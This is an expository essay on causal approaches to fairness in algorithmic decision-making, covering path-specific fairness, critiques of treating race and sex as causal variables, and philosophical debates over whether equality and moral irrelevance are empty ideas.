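The indirect effect in the COMPAS data runs from race through earlier offences and the current charge. Rho and colleagues used defendant data from the same source, but their graph contains no such path. Researchers therefore have to agree that a path exists before they can measure how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

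The fictional teams don't follow the figures mechanically. The COMPAS team removes the direct and spurious effects and keeps the indirect one. The credit team could remove the indirect effect and lose less than half as much accuracy, but keeps it after talking to a regulatory consultant, because the variables on the path reflect how customers spend their money. This argument is about relevance, and the team could have made it whether the loss was 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

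Trading accuracy for equality at a fixed rate would also give perverse results. In the salary example, removing the direct path first narrows the gap by 2 and adds 1 to the error. If the employer had paid men 6 extra instead of 2, removing the path first would narrow the gap by 6 but add 9 to the error, because the error is measured against salaries that discrimination has distorted more. A designer who removed a path only if doing so narrowed the gap by at least 1 for each unit of added error would correct the milder discrimination and keep the more severe.

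Accuracy still matters to anyone who accepts that a decision-maker's needs can justify a disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the EU's Court of Justice has, in some rulings, used a loss of accuracy to support claims of business necessity. Measuring the loss can show whether a bank's claim is well founded or exaggerated, but a judge must decide how large a loss the bank should bear.

### Judging a rule by its consequences

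Someone could ignore paths altogether and ask which admissions policy has the best results. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, defend something close to this. They study a college with limited places that sees each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with record $x$ is

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{applicant is in the under-represented group}].$$

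The second term adds $\lambda$ for applicants from the under-represented group and nothing for anyone else. If $\lambda = 0.2$, the college will prefer an applicant from that group to one outside it whose chance of graduating is up to 20 percentage points higher. People can disagree about the value of $\lambda$, but it can't be negative.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying common causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, are almost always *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning there is another policy that everyone with preferences of this kind would favour, whatever value they give $\lambda$. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions form a negligible fraction of all possible distributions of applicants. In their admissions example, a college that adopted any of these definitions would have fewer graduates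 and a less diverse student body than it could have had.

Under one prominent definition, they prove that the college must give every applicant the same chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness shows how this can happen. Suppose each applicant could have had any test score if their race had been different. The definition then requires their chance of admission to equal the average chance across all the records they might have had. For the applicant with the highest chance, that average can be as high only if every record in it has the same chance, so all applicants of the other race must have that chance too. The same reasoning in reverse applies to everyone of the applicant's own race. The insurer in the red car example avoided this because each driver had only one possible record as a member of the other race.

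An admissions lottery can produce both fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another policy. Suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants, 40 of them from an under-represented group. Half of each group have high scores and a 90 per cent chance of graduating, while the others have a 50 per cent chance. A lottery admits about 20 people from the under-represented group and produces 35 graduates on average. If the college instead admits all 20 high scorers and one low scorer from that group, along with 29 high scorers from the other group, it can expect 44.6 graduates and has a slightly more diverse class.

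This is a serious problem for people who support a causal definition because they expect it to help disadvantaged applicants. Where the theorem applies, the college could both admit more of them and produce more graduates. But Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that admitting one student doesn't affect another's chance of graduating, and they leave out any benefits of diversity to other students. So the theorem doesn't refute Kusner and colleagues' hope that fairer lending would gradually weaken prejudice.

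The comparison of policies also rests on the value judgment that only graduation and diversity matter. Someone may think that each applicant is entitled to a decision untouched by the effects of race, even if the college ends up with fewer graduates. Another person may object to any direct use of race, including the use that admitted the extra low scorer. The theorem doesn't cover either person's preferences, so neither has to prefer the dominating policy. They might still change their minds if their view meant giving up enough graduates or diversity, and they can use the calculation to see how much it would give up.

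Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the labels are flexible by imagining an admissions committee that allows race to affect decisions directly, as affirmative action, but blocks its influence through culturally biased tests. This reverses the labelling that Pearl found in employment law, where the direct path is the unfair one. The committee could know how many students will graduate and still not know whether it may use race to choose them.

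### Asking people what is fair

The labels might instead come from the public. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people online in autumn 2017. They told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a program to help decide whom to release on bail. Respondents then rated on a seven-point scale how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, including current charges, school grades and whether defendants "often feel left out of things".

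Most respondents considered half of the ten unfair to use, and on several there was no clear consensus. To explain the judgements, the team proposed eight properties that a feature might have:

- Courts can assess it reliably.
- It is relevant to the decision.
- It is private.
- The person chose it.
- It causes reoffending.
- Using it creates a vicious cycle.
- Using it produces unequal outcomes between groups.
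- Membership of a protected group causes it.

In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74 per cent of their explanations, and reliability and causing reoffending in more than 40 per cent each. They gave a reason outside the list provided less than 3 per cent of the time, though seeing the list may have encouraged them to choose from it.

A simple statistical model used a respondent's ratings of the eight properties to predict, with more than 85 per cent accuracy, whether they would call a feature fair. Six of the properties contributed significantly. The two that didn't, unequal outcomes and being caused by group membership, are the closest to the concerns of causal fairness. People may care less about paths from race than researchers do. Or respondents who worried about race may also have rated the same features as irrelevant or unreliable, so that these two properties added little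 to the prediction.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a single model predicted the judgements of people who disagreed, so they attribute most of the disagreement to different beliefs about the features, particularly about causes, rather than to different moral reasoning. If this pattern is common, much of the argument over labels is about facts. Suppose 60 per cent of people think that having friends with arrest records makes a defendant more likely to reoffend, 40 per cent think it doesn't, and everyone considers the feature fair only if it raises that likelihood. A good study of reoffending could then end the dispute without changing anyone's moral views.

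There are two reasons to doubt that it is all about facts. First, "relevant for making this decision" can mean that a feature predicts reoffending or that a judge ought to consider it, and in the second sense the rating already contains the moral judgement. Second, people may decide that a feature is unfair and then rate it as unreliable to match. The team anticipated this problem and ran a separate survey that asked about the properties without mentioning fairness.

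Other researchers have tried to build people's answers into a definition of fairness. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) describes experiments in which participants say which attributes are a "morally acceptable" basis for predicting crime and compare pairs of defendants. A definition built this way depends on who takes part. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that people's political views and their own experience of bail decisions influenced which features they thought fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, notes that the evidence comes almost entirely from Western democracies. These findings don't refute the hopeful conclusion, because political differences may reflect different factual beliefs about crime.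 But they make it risky to treat one sample as representative of the public.

Even unanimous agreement that a practice is fair doesn't prove that it is. Large majorities once thought it fair to keep married women out of many jobs, and an accurate survey of their views wouldn't have made it fair. Agreement has more weight when people reach it independently, know the relevant facts and include those the practice would disadvantage. It also matters politically, because a public court that uses information most citizens consider unfair owes them a justification, even if they are wrong. But using surveys to decide which attributes are protected and which causal paths are admissible relies on a principle about who should decide, and surveys can't supply that principle.

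### When evidence removes a reason

Evidence is strongest when a label rests on a false factual claim. If an employer defends a typing test on the grounds that it predicts performance, and a good study finds no connection, that defence fails. The employer might offer another, such as that the test is cheap or that applicants expect it, and researchers could check some of those claims too. Evidence can also support the use of a feature. A critic who argues that the test merely reflects family income would have to reconsider if it predicted performance just as well among applicants with the same family income.

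Sometimes such a finding leaves little to argue about. In Plečko and Bareinboim's credit data, removing the direct effect of sex had no clear effect on how accurately defaults were predicted. A bank with similar customers could hardly claim that it needed to treat men and women differently to avoid losses. Its managers could agree to remove the direct effect without agreeing on how much accuracy to give up for fairness, as long as they all gave fairness some weight. They would need to agree on that trade-off only when deciding whether to remove the indirect effect, which does reduce accuracy.

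## Whether the causal graph already contains moral judgements

Plečko and Bareinboim could measure the direct effect of sex in the credit data only because their causal graph separated it from the indirect effects. Most researchers treat drawing such a graph as a scientific task and deciding which of its paths are admissible as an ethical one. On this view, whether an arrow from race to income is correct doesn't depend on whether the resulting gap is fair, so economists who disagree about its fairness should draw the same arrow.

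Values influence which causal graphs people choose to draw. A researcher may study race and bail because she cares about injustice, but her answer needn't depend on that concern. Critics of the division of labour go further, arguing that nobody can draw race or sex as a separate variable without first deciding what race or sex is, and that moral views affect this decision.

### Race as a switch

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements with invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a stereotypically white name, such as Emily or Greg, or a stereotypically black one, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names got more callbacks. Social scientists call this an *audit study* and often regard it as the best kind of evidence for discrimination, because the résumés are otherwise alike.

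Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the usual interpretation of such studies, which treats race like a drug given to one of two identical patients. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that make-up or a changed name gets round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. But she argues that a treatment has to leave the rest of the person intact, whereas the signs of race change how people interpret everything else about someone. A police officer might see the same hooded sweatshirt as clothing on a white teenager and as a threat on a black one, so even identically dressed teenagers would differ to the officer in more than race.

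Kohler-Hausmann is a *constructivist* about race. She holds that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation turned certain bodily features into markers of social difference, and that "race" refers to this whole arrangement, not to the markers. On this view, researchers are wrong to think that changing the markers isolates race.

Even deciding who has the markers can be hard. The US Justice Department spent more than three years trying to prove that a sheriff in Alamance County, North Carolina, discriminated against Hispanic people. Its expert had two observers watch the roads and count the traffic offenders who looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the study because the observers had not followed a stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, and the department lost the case.

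So far the dispute is sociological, since we can describe how officers interpret sweatshirts without approving or disapproving. It becomes moral when Kohler-Hausmann claims that discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*, which, like "cruel", both describes and evaluates an action. She argues that we can't detect discrimination by measuring causes alone, because we also need a theory of what is fair given what race is.

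A defender of the division of labour can agree with that. The graph has an arrow from race to callbacks, and someone calls the arrow "discrimination" afterwards. Kohler-Hausmann's criticism affects the graph itself only if we need the moral theory to specify the arrow.

### Causes and constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many of the "effects" of sex in causal graphs are *constitutive* features, meaning they are part of what sex is as a social category. A rock causes a window to break because it hits the window before the window breaks, and we can describe the rock without mentioning the window. August, by contrast, doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is by definition a summer month there.

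Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is with religion. They argue that Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. A causal graph might instead have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the Pope's authority. If these were separate effects, all Catholics could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find absurd.

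They apply the same reasoning to Berkeley. Causal models assume *modularity*, which means we can change one structural equation without changing the others. To find the direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, we set the department to mathematics for everyone, and then change sex in the equation for admission. This assumes that setting the department doesn't change the admission equation. But if part of what it means to be a woman is to belong to the group that society steers away from mathematics, sex would have a different meaning in a world where women applied to mathematics as often as men, and an admissions committee might respond to it differently.

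Suppose a committee takes one point off women's scores for every 10 percentage points by which men's share of the mathematics applicants exceeds women's. If 80 per cent of the applicants are men, the deduction is 6 points. If equal numbers of men and women applied, the deduction would fall to zero, so a modeller who equalised applications but kept the 6-point deduction would be wrong.

The modeller could correct this within the causal graph by adding an arrow from one year's applications to the next year's deduction. For a woman suing over this year's rejection, 6 points is the right figure, since her own application hardly changes the pattern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can belong to a category without having all the features associated with it. They imagine Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six, but their claim is about what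 a category means across a whole society.

The criticism therefore applies more strongly to imagined societies than to questions about one applicant. In Bothmann and colleagues' ideal world, being black has no effect on schooling, policing or the risk of re-arrest. If those effects are part of what being black now means, it isn't clear that anyone in that world is black in the same sense.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with earlobes to show that the constitutive features matter morally. In their example, an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it seems a different kind of wrong from rejecting women. If society encouraged people with attached earlobes to study the humanities rather than mathematics, the officer's decision would begin to resemble sex discrimination. So the direct path from sex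 to admission is objectionable partly because of patterns that the graph represents as separate, indirect paths.

This argument starts from the moral view that rejecting women is a special kind of wrong, and infers from it what sex must be. Someone who thinks it equally wrong to reject people for any irrelevant trait they can't change won't accept that view, so the argument gives them no reason to count department choice as part of sex. Two people could therefore draw the Berkeley graph differently because they disagree about why discrimination is wrong, which the division of labour is supposed to prevent.

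Hu's *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2024) extends the constitutive view to programs that use variables correlated with race. She defines being of a certain race as occupying a social position on the basis of bodily traits, where a set of statistical regularities marks out that position. A program that acts on the correlations that make up this position therefore acts on race. If living in a segregated district is part of being black in America, a lender that uses postcodes is using race itself, and there is no separate path from race through postcode to the label.

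A taste for red cars, however, presumably isn't part of anyone's race, even if it is correlated with race. Somebody has to decide which correlations count as part of race. One sociological test might be how widely people recognise a correlation and act on it. Sociologists would then have a larger role, but the moral judgements could still be made after they had finished. But if a modeller counts a correlation as part of race because acting on it seems unjust, the moral judgement is in the definition of the variable instead of the label, and readers are less likely to notice it.

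### What an experiment holds fixed

Many researchers avoid the question of what race is by measuring the effect of *perceiving* someone's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that this only raises the question of what people perceive. The researcher has to vary everything that belongs to the perception of race and hold the "non-race" features constant, and so must decide which features belong in each group.

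Suppose researchers send out résumés that vary both the applicant's name and address, and find these callback rates:

| | Address in a mostly white area | Address in a mostly black area |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically white name | 10% | 8% |
| Stereotypically black name | 7% | 5% |

If the address is a separate feature, the researchers should hold it constant, and the effect of perceiving race is 3 points. If employers' idea of someone's race includes a neighbourhood, the address should change with the name, and the effect is 5 points. People can agree on all four rates and still disagree about which figure measures the effect of race.

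Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that what employers imagine when they read a name is an empirical question, which psychologists could investigate. But they find that researchers sometimes hold constant a feature that the researchers themselves seem to regard as part of perceiving race. This would be a mistake if the aim were to measure the whole effect of the perception, but it makes sense if the researcher thinks that applicants who share the feature are entitled to equal treatment. In that case, a moral view has determined the design of the experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend both the sociological and the moral assumptions behind these tests, though they don't conclude that experiments can't test for discrimination.

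Analysts of existing records make similar choices. In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, Hu describes two experts estimating the effect of race on sentencing. One analyses people who have violated parole separately from people who haven't, because he considers them distinct groups whatever their race. The other objects that race affects who has a parole violation, so separating the groups distorts the estimate. Hu regards this as a disagreement about race, presented as one about statistical method. She also calls it naïve to suppose that researchers settle their theory of society before applying neutral statistics to it. She thinks statisticians face professional pressure to picture the world in ways that suit their methods.

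But some of the assumptions she criticises are factual. In a dispute about police violence, one group of researchers argued that arrest records give misleading estimates of racial bias if the police stop black people for more minor offences. Another group replied that a second bias, such as officers feeling more threatened when they meet black people, might exactly cancel the first. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and the records alone can't show whether it happened. But the assumption is about how officers behave, so whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone's moral outlook.

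### Jamal and his white counterparts

Path-specific methods require more detail than an audit study because they change a person's record as well as their race. Lily Hu's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) gives the example of Jamal, a black student with a 3.7 grade-point average (GPA) in his third year at Pomona, a predominantly black high school. To find out whether an employer treated him fairly, we must compare him with the white applicant he would have been. Hu describes three possible versions of that applicant.

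| White counterpart | School | GPA | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | 3.7 | None, as in an audit study |
| Greg1 | Pomona | 3.9 | Average black–white gap at Pomona |
| Greg2 | Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | 3.82 | National black–white gap |

One could also use the gap across the state, or the gap among third-year students only. Suppose the employer calls back everyone with a GPA of at least 3.85. It rejects Jamal, and it would have rejected Greg and Greg2 but called back Greg1. With a threshold of 3.8, it would have called back Greg2 as well. So whether the employer treated Jamal differently from his white counterpart depends on which gap we use, and Hu says each is "as empirically rooted as any other".

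That is true of the gaps as statistics, but they aren't equally good estimates of a particular causal effect. In Hu's example, the unfair influence on Jamal's GPA is his school's hostility to black students. The national gap is poor evidence of how much this lowered his grades, because it also reflects differences between schools, regions and family incomes. The gap at Pomona is better evidence, although the black and white students there may come from different kinds of family. A modeller could look for better evidence still, and could be wrong about the size of the effect.

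The facts don't settle whether hostility at Pomona is the only thing to correct for. Someone who thinks segregation wronged Jamal by sending him to Pomona will want to compare him with a student at Diamond Ranch. Someone who thinks an employer should correct only for what happened inside the school will choose a white student at Pomona. They disagree about whether to include the path from race through choice of school, so a defender of the division of labour can answer that this is one more path to label. The example shows that research alone can't identify a single correct white counterpart, but not that the arrows themselves contain moral judgements.

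### Do the labels explain anything?

Hu next argues that labelling paths is circular. A designer labels some paths unfair, removes their effects and looks at who gets hired. If the result matches what the designer already thought fair, the labels seem right, but only because they reproduce a judgement the designer made without them. If it doesn't, the designer changes the labels. Hu concludes that moral judgements about outcomes shape our causal diagrams, "not the other way around", and asks what the causal reasoning adds.

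Hu would start from the outcomes. Stuyvesant High School, a selective public school in New York, once admitted fewer than ten black students in a year. Hu thinks we can decide whether this was unfair by asking what elite public schools are for and how much racial balance matters in them, without tracing causal paths. She also thinks the injustice of racial gaps in American health doesn't depend on how healthy black people would have been in some counterfactual world. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity implies otherwise, since it excludes differences that result from patients' preferences.

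One reply to the charge of circularity is that all moral reasoning involves adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. The philosopher John Rawls called the aim of this process *reflective equilibrium*. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong will probably revise that principle after considering a family that lies to the secret police about the refugees it is hiding. The revised principle still has content, because it rules out most lies, including some the person would have liked to excuse.

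The reply works only if judgements about outcomes sometimes give way too. They do in the Berkeley case, where many people suspect the admissions committees when they see the overall admission rates, then drop the suspicion when they see the rates for each department. Hu could say that they changed their minds because of a second table, not a causal diagram. But not every table would have had that effect. Among applicants who received an offer letter, the admission rate is 100 per cent for both sexes, and that wouldn't remove anyone's suspicion. An applicant chooses a department before the committee decides, so the choice can help explain the decision, whereas an offer letter is a result of it. People need some causal understanding to see why one comparison matters and the other doesn't.

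Kilbertus and colleagues prove that different causal structures can produce the same records, which creates a further difficulty for Hu. Two firms could have the same records even if good performance comes from training in one and from colleagues helping only one group in the other. If our moral judgements were about recorded outcomes alone, we would judge these firms the same way, but most people would judge them differently.

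Hu's criticism does apply to a designer who keeps changing the labels until the hiring figures look acceptable and then cites the causal analysis as proof that they are fair. The labels support that claim only if the designer can give a reason for them that also holds in other cases, and is prepared to accept some unwelcome results that follow from it.

### Keeping race in the graph

To answer the objection that nobody can switch a person's race, Kusner and colleagues treat race as shorthand for many specific interventions, such as changing the name on a form, a person's appearance, the neighbourhood they grew up in or the school they attended. Each change is reasonably clear, and none requires a view about what race ultimately is.

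The researcher then has too many changes to choose from, since even these four components give 15 ways to change at least one. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, adds that the researcher must defend the chosen intervention as a test of discrimination. He imagines an experiment that changes a future child's race by altering the genes of a fetus. Even if this made sense, it would be the wrong test for a woman who was refused a job last week, because she would probably never have applied had she spent her whole life as a person of another race.

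Treating race as shorthand for a list of features removes a vague variable from the causal graph, but someone must still choose the features. The choice matters especially for counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to be free of every effect of the attribute. A program must correct for differences in schooling if the list includes schooling, but it may use schooling freely if the list contains only names and appearance, because schooling then isn't an effect of race.

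Weinberger proposes that an audit study manipulates a *signal* of race. An ordinary intervention cuts the arrows that lead into a variable, so when researchers assign names to résumés at random, the names no longer depend on anyone's race. The experiment works because employers don't know this and still take a name like "Lakisha" as information about race. If they knew the names were random, they would have no reason to treat the résumés differently.

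Weinberger keeps race as a variable rather than replacing it with the employer's perception of it. The perception can explain why an employer rejects a candidate but not her qualifications, which may be due to earlier discrimination. He argues that constructivists can accept his account, because race can be socially constructed without being reducible to the signals by which people recognise it.

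He also says that whether something counts as a signal for race depends partly on normative questions about discrimination. Suppose an experiment shows that employers call back fewer applicants photographed with dreadlocks. To decide whether this is racial discrimination, we need to know how closely employers associate the hairstyle with black people. We may also need to decide whether an employer is entitled to ask workers to give it up. Choosing a signal therefore still involves moral judgement, but once we have chosen one, its effect on callbacks is an empirical question.

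Signal manipulation covers only part of what a causal graph represents. Weinberger limits his account to cases in which a person or institution detects someone's race, and sets aside redlining and wider social patterns as more complicated. In the Berkeley admissions case, changing the sex on an application form would help us test the arrow from sex to admission. Signal manipulation is less useful for the arrow from sex to department, because no single signal explains why women applied where they did.

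Constructivists can also keep race as a cause by using *causal abstraction*, which researchers applied to discrimination in 2025. The idea is that one variable can summarise many more detailed ones, as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Let $\tau$ be the rule that turns the detailed facts into the summary. Let $M(x)$ be what happens in the detailed model when we set the detailed variables to $x$, and $\bar{M}(\tau(x))$ what happens in the summary model when we set the summary to the matching value. The summary is accurate if

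$$\tau(M(x)) = \bar{M}(\tau(x))$$

for every $x$ that the rule covers. In other words, we must get the same answer whether we change the details and then summarise, or summarise first and then change the summary. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so raising the total has no single effect.

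In the callback example, we could let the name alone stand for race. Race then lowers callbacks by 3 points at either address, and address is a separate variable that race may influence. Or we could let name and address together stand for race, so that changing race means changing both. Race then lowers callbacks by 5 points, and because address is now part of race, it would be a mistake to draw an arrow from race to address. Both models fit the data and satisfy modularity, which answers the objection that a socially constructed category can't appear in a causal model.

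The data rule out some summaries. If we counted an applicant as black when either the name or the address suggested it, the callback rate for black applicants could be 8, 7 or 5 per cent depending on the details, so race would have no single effect. But we can't use the data to choose between the two summaries that work. Someone who picks the second because it seems unjust to penalise people for where segregation has put them is making a moral judgement, and abstraction requires them to write it down as part of $\tau$.

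An employer who ignored both name and address would satisfy either model, but the choice of model could still matter legally. A lender that used only addresses would be responding to race indirectly under the first model and directly under the second. American regulators no longer apply disparate-impact liability to car loans, but if a court adopted the second model, the lender might still be liable for treating applicants differently by race.

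### Do causal relations themselves depend on values?

Moral views also influence causal models in disputes unrelated to race. *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement* (Statham, 2018) examines debates about alternative energy and argues that people's values affect which variables they hold fixed. For example, one person might take electricity demand as given and ask which power stations can meet it, while another treats demand as something policy could reduce. Their graphs will differ, but both could be correct because they answer different questions.

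Psychologists have found that moral norms affect which event people name as the cause of an outcome. If two people take the last two pens from a desk and only one had permission, people tend to say the other person caused the shortage. Some philosophers infer that causation itself is partly normative. *Norms in Actual Causation* (McDonald, 2024) argues that the evidence better supports an account of causation without norms. Even if that argument is wrong, the finding is about how people single out one cause of a particular event. A causal graph of this example would have an arrow from each person to the shortage, regardless of who had permission.

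Hu defends a more radical view in two recent papers. *Normative Facts and Causal Structure* argues that causal order depends on moral and political facts where race and sex are concerned. *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused an outcome assume the answer.

The callback example supports a more limited version of this. Whether "race lowers callbacks by 5 points" is true depends on whether address is part of race, and people may disagree about that for moral reasons. That disagreement doesn't affect whether a black name and an address in a black area together halve an applicant's chance of a callback. If a modeller publishes all four callback rates, and not just a single "effect of race", readers with a different view of what race includes can work out the effect themselves.

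## Whether moral irrelevance is a fact or a principle

People who read the same callback rates may disagree about whether an applicant's address is part of the applicant's race and still agree that an employer should ignore race. If asked why, they would probably say that race is irrelevant to the job, meaning that it gives an employer no good reason to prefer one applicant to another. "Irrelevant" could also mean that race doesn't predict how well people work, which a researcher could test, but few people would change their minds about hiring if a study found a small correlation. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who says race gives an employer no good reason to prefer an applicant is stating a fact or adopting a moral principle.

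### Treating like cases alike

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a just distribution follows a proportion. If two people have claims of size $c_1$ and $c_2$, their shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ should satisfy

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} = \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

People with equal claims get equal shares, and someone with twice the claim gets twice as much. *Constitutional Law and Equality* contrasts this proportional rule with the Stoic idea that all people are equal because they share a common humanity. Aristotle saw that the rule doesn't settle what counts as merit, which is the most disputed point. Everyone agrees that shares should match merit of some sort, he wrote, but democrats measure merit by free birth, oligarchs by wealth and aristocrats by virtue.

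In the *Politics*, Aristotle gave an example where the answer seems obvious. The best flutes should go to the best players, even if others are richer or better born, because neither money nor ancestry helps anyone play.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Any two people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone establishes which of these are relevant. Judges can usually take the answer from the statute they are applying. Under a law against murder, it matters whether the defendant killed someone, not whether he has red hair. But we can't use a statute to decide whether the statute itself is just. A judge who applied a law banning black people from public parks to every black person without exception would be treating like cases alike by the standard of that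 law.

Fairness through unawareness has the same gap, because whoever decides what goes into a person's record decides which likenesses count.

### Is equality an empty idea?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that if we need outside values to determine who is alike, equality is superfluous once we have those values, and we should stop appealing to it.

Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* sets out the argument. "Likes" must mean people who are alike in a respect that matters morally, because no two people are alike in every respect, and if being alike in some respect were enough, we would have to treat everyone the same. But anyone who says that two people are alike in a morally important respect has already accepted a rule about how to treat them, and could apply that rule to each of them separately without mentioning equality.

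Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book, uses a dispute about voting to find the moral part of such a rule. Someone proposes giving graduates two votes each, and a critic argues as follows:

1. People are equal in their rationality.
2. Under the proposal, their votes have unequal weight.
3. Votes ought to have weight according to the voter's rationality.
4. So the proposal is wrong.

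We can check the claims about rationality and the weight of votes, though we first have to decide how finely to measure rationality. An intelligence test would show large differences between voters, while a test of whether someone can reason at all would show hardly any. The third claim links the other two, and Waldron locates the prescriptive part of the argument there. This linking claim contains no reference to equality, and it would even support unequal votes if people differed in the relevant kind of rationality.

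Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky thinks we need the concept of equality because we can't learn from any other concept that it matters when officials treat people differently. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that emptiness is part of what the word "equality" means.

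Suppose a city's hiring program interviews every applicant from one district and none from another, and nobody knows why. An official who cares about equality will demand an explanation before she knows which explanations would be good enough. Westen could call her demand a rule that public bodies must give reasons, and Chemerinsky would reply that this is only equality under another name. Under either name, neither could use the demand to decide whether living in one district is a good reason for an interview.

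Waldron thinks that a deeper idea of equality can help with that decision. In his example, Israel had too few gas masks for everyone during Iraqi missile attacks, and the government gave them to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories. It could have prioritised rescue workers, or the people most likely to be hurt. Each policy treats like cases alike by its own criterion. But even people who get no mask have an interest in rescue workers surviving. Giving masks to the most vulnerable also takes everyone's interests seriously. If people with sealed rooms have a 10 per cent chance of harm and people without them have a 50 per cent chance, giving masks to the second group brings the risks closer together. Non-citizens gain nothing from the citizens-only policy, and Waldron concludes that the government fails to show *equal concern* for everyone it rules.

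The principle of equal concern rules out one criterion but does not choose between the other two. Waldron accepts that people disagree about what the principle requires, but he denies that this makes it empty. It is a moral principle, since a government that cared only about its own citizens could accept every fact about masks and missiles and still reject the principle.

Burton objects to Westen's argument by claiming that rules are just as empty as equality. To decide whether the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers hanging a state governor in effigy, a court must ask whether the act is more like criticising the governor in public or actually hanging the governor, and the words of the rule don't settle which similarity matters. Burton argues that if we had to abandon equality because it depends on outside judgements about likeness, we would have to abandon rules too. An employer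 who adopts the rule "ignore whatever isn't job-related" faces the same problem when an applicant needs a year to recover her former speed, because the rule doesn't settle whether that year is job-related.

### What a practice is for

In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) rejects as "quite certainly false" the general view that anyone who calls a trait morally irrelevant thereby adopts a certain kind of moral principle. If an official gives black people less welfare merely because they are black, Williams thinks the official has no moral principle, only "a purely arbitrary assertion of will", like that of a mad emperor who executes everyone with three Rs in their name. On the view Williams rejects, the official has one moral principle and his critics have another.

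In support, he argues that racists usually claim that black people are stupid or irresponsible, rather than saying only that they treat them differently on principle. Such a claim might at least be a relevant reason if it were true, so racists broadly share other people's idea of what counts as a reason. Their mistake is to choose the policy first and then believe, or pretend to believe, whatever would support it.

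If Williams is right, facts can do a great deal to counter discrimination of this kind, because the discriminator justifies the policy with a claim that research can refute. But his observation is about what most racists say, so it doesn't refute the rare racist who offers no excuse. It also helps little when the supposed reason is true, as when an employer marks down the engineer for her career break and has no false belief about her speed.

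Williams argues that the nature of some goods fixes the proper grounds for distributing them. He calls it a necessary truth that, preventive care aside, the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. Where patients have to pay, poor people go without treatment that rich people with the same illness receive, which Williams calls irrational. He considers the objection that illness gives people a right to treatment, while money merely gives them the power to secure it. He accepts the distinction but thinks it only clarifies his charge of irrationality, because what happens depends too little on reasons when poor people can't use their rights.

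Goods that people earn are more open to dispute. A defender of expensive private schools might say that they exist to maintain a tradition of leadership, which the children of former pupils are best able to carry on. Williams allows that such a disagreement can be genuine. But it is also about what education is for, and he thinks education can rationally serve only a limited number of purposes.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the essay divide the argument about medicine into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that our reasons for distributing a good in a certain way should reflect our reasons for providing it. The second is that we provide health care because it makes sick people well. The conclusion is that we should distribute health care according to medical need. An anthropologist could confirm the second premise by studying hospitals, but no such study could confirm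 the first, because it is a claim about how we should distribute goods.

A purpose can also be bad. Suppose some white families start a private school so that their children can avoid black classmates. Given this purpose, race is relevant to admission, just as playing well is relevant to getting a flute. Williams could reply that keeping children apart isn't a purpose that education can rationally serve, but he would then be judging which purposes are acceptable, not reporting what the school's founders wanted. Whether a trait is relevant to a given purpose is therefore a factual matter, but we must still judge the purpose acceptable before it can justify a decision.

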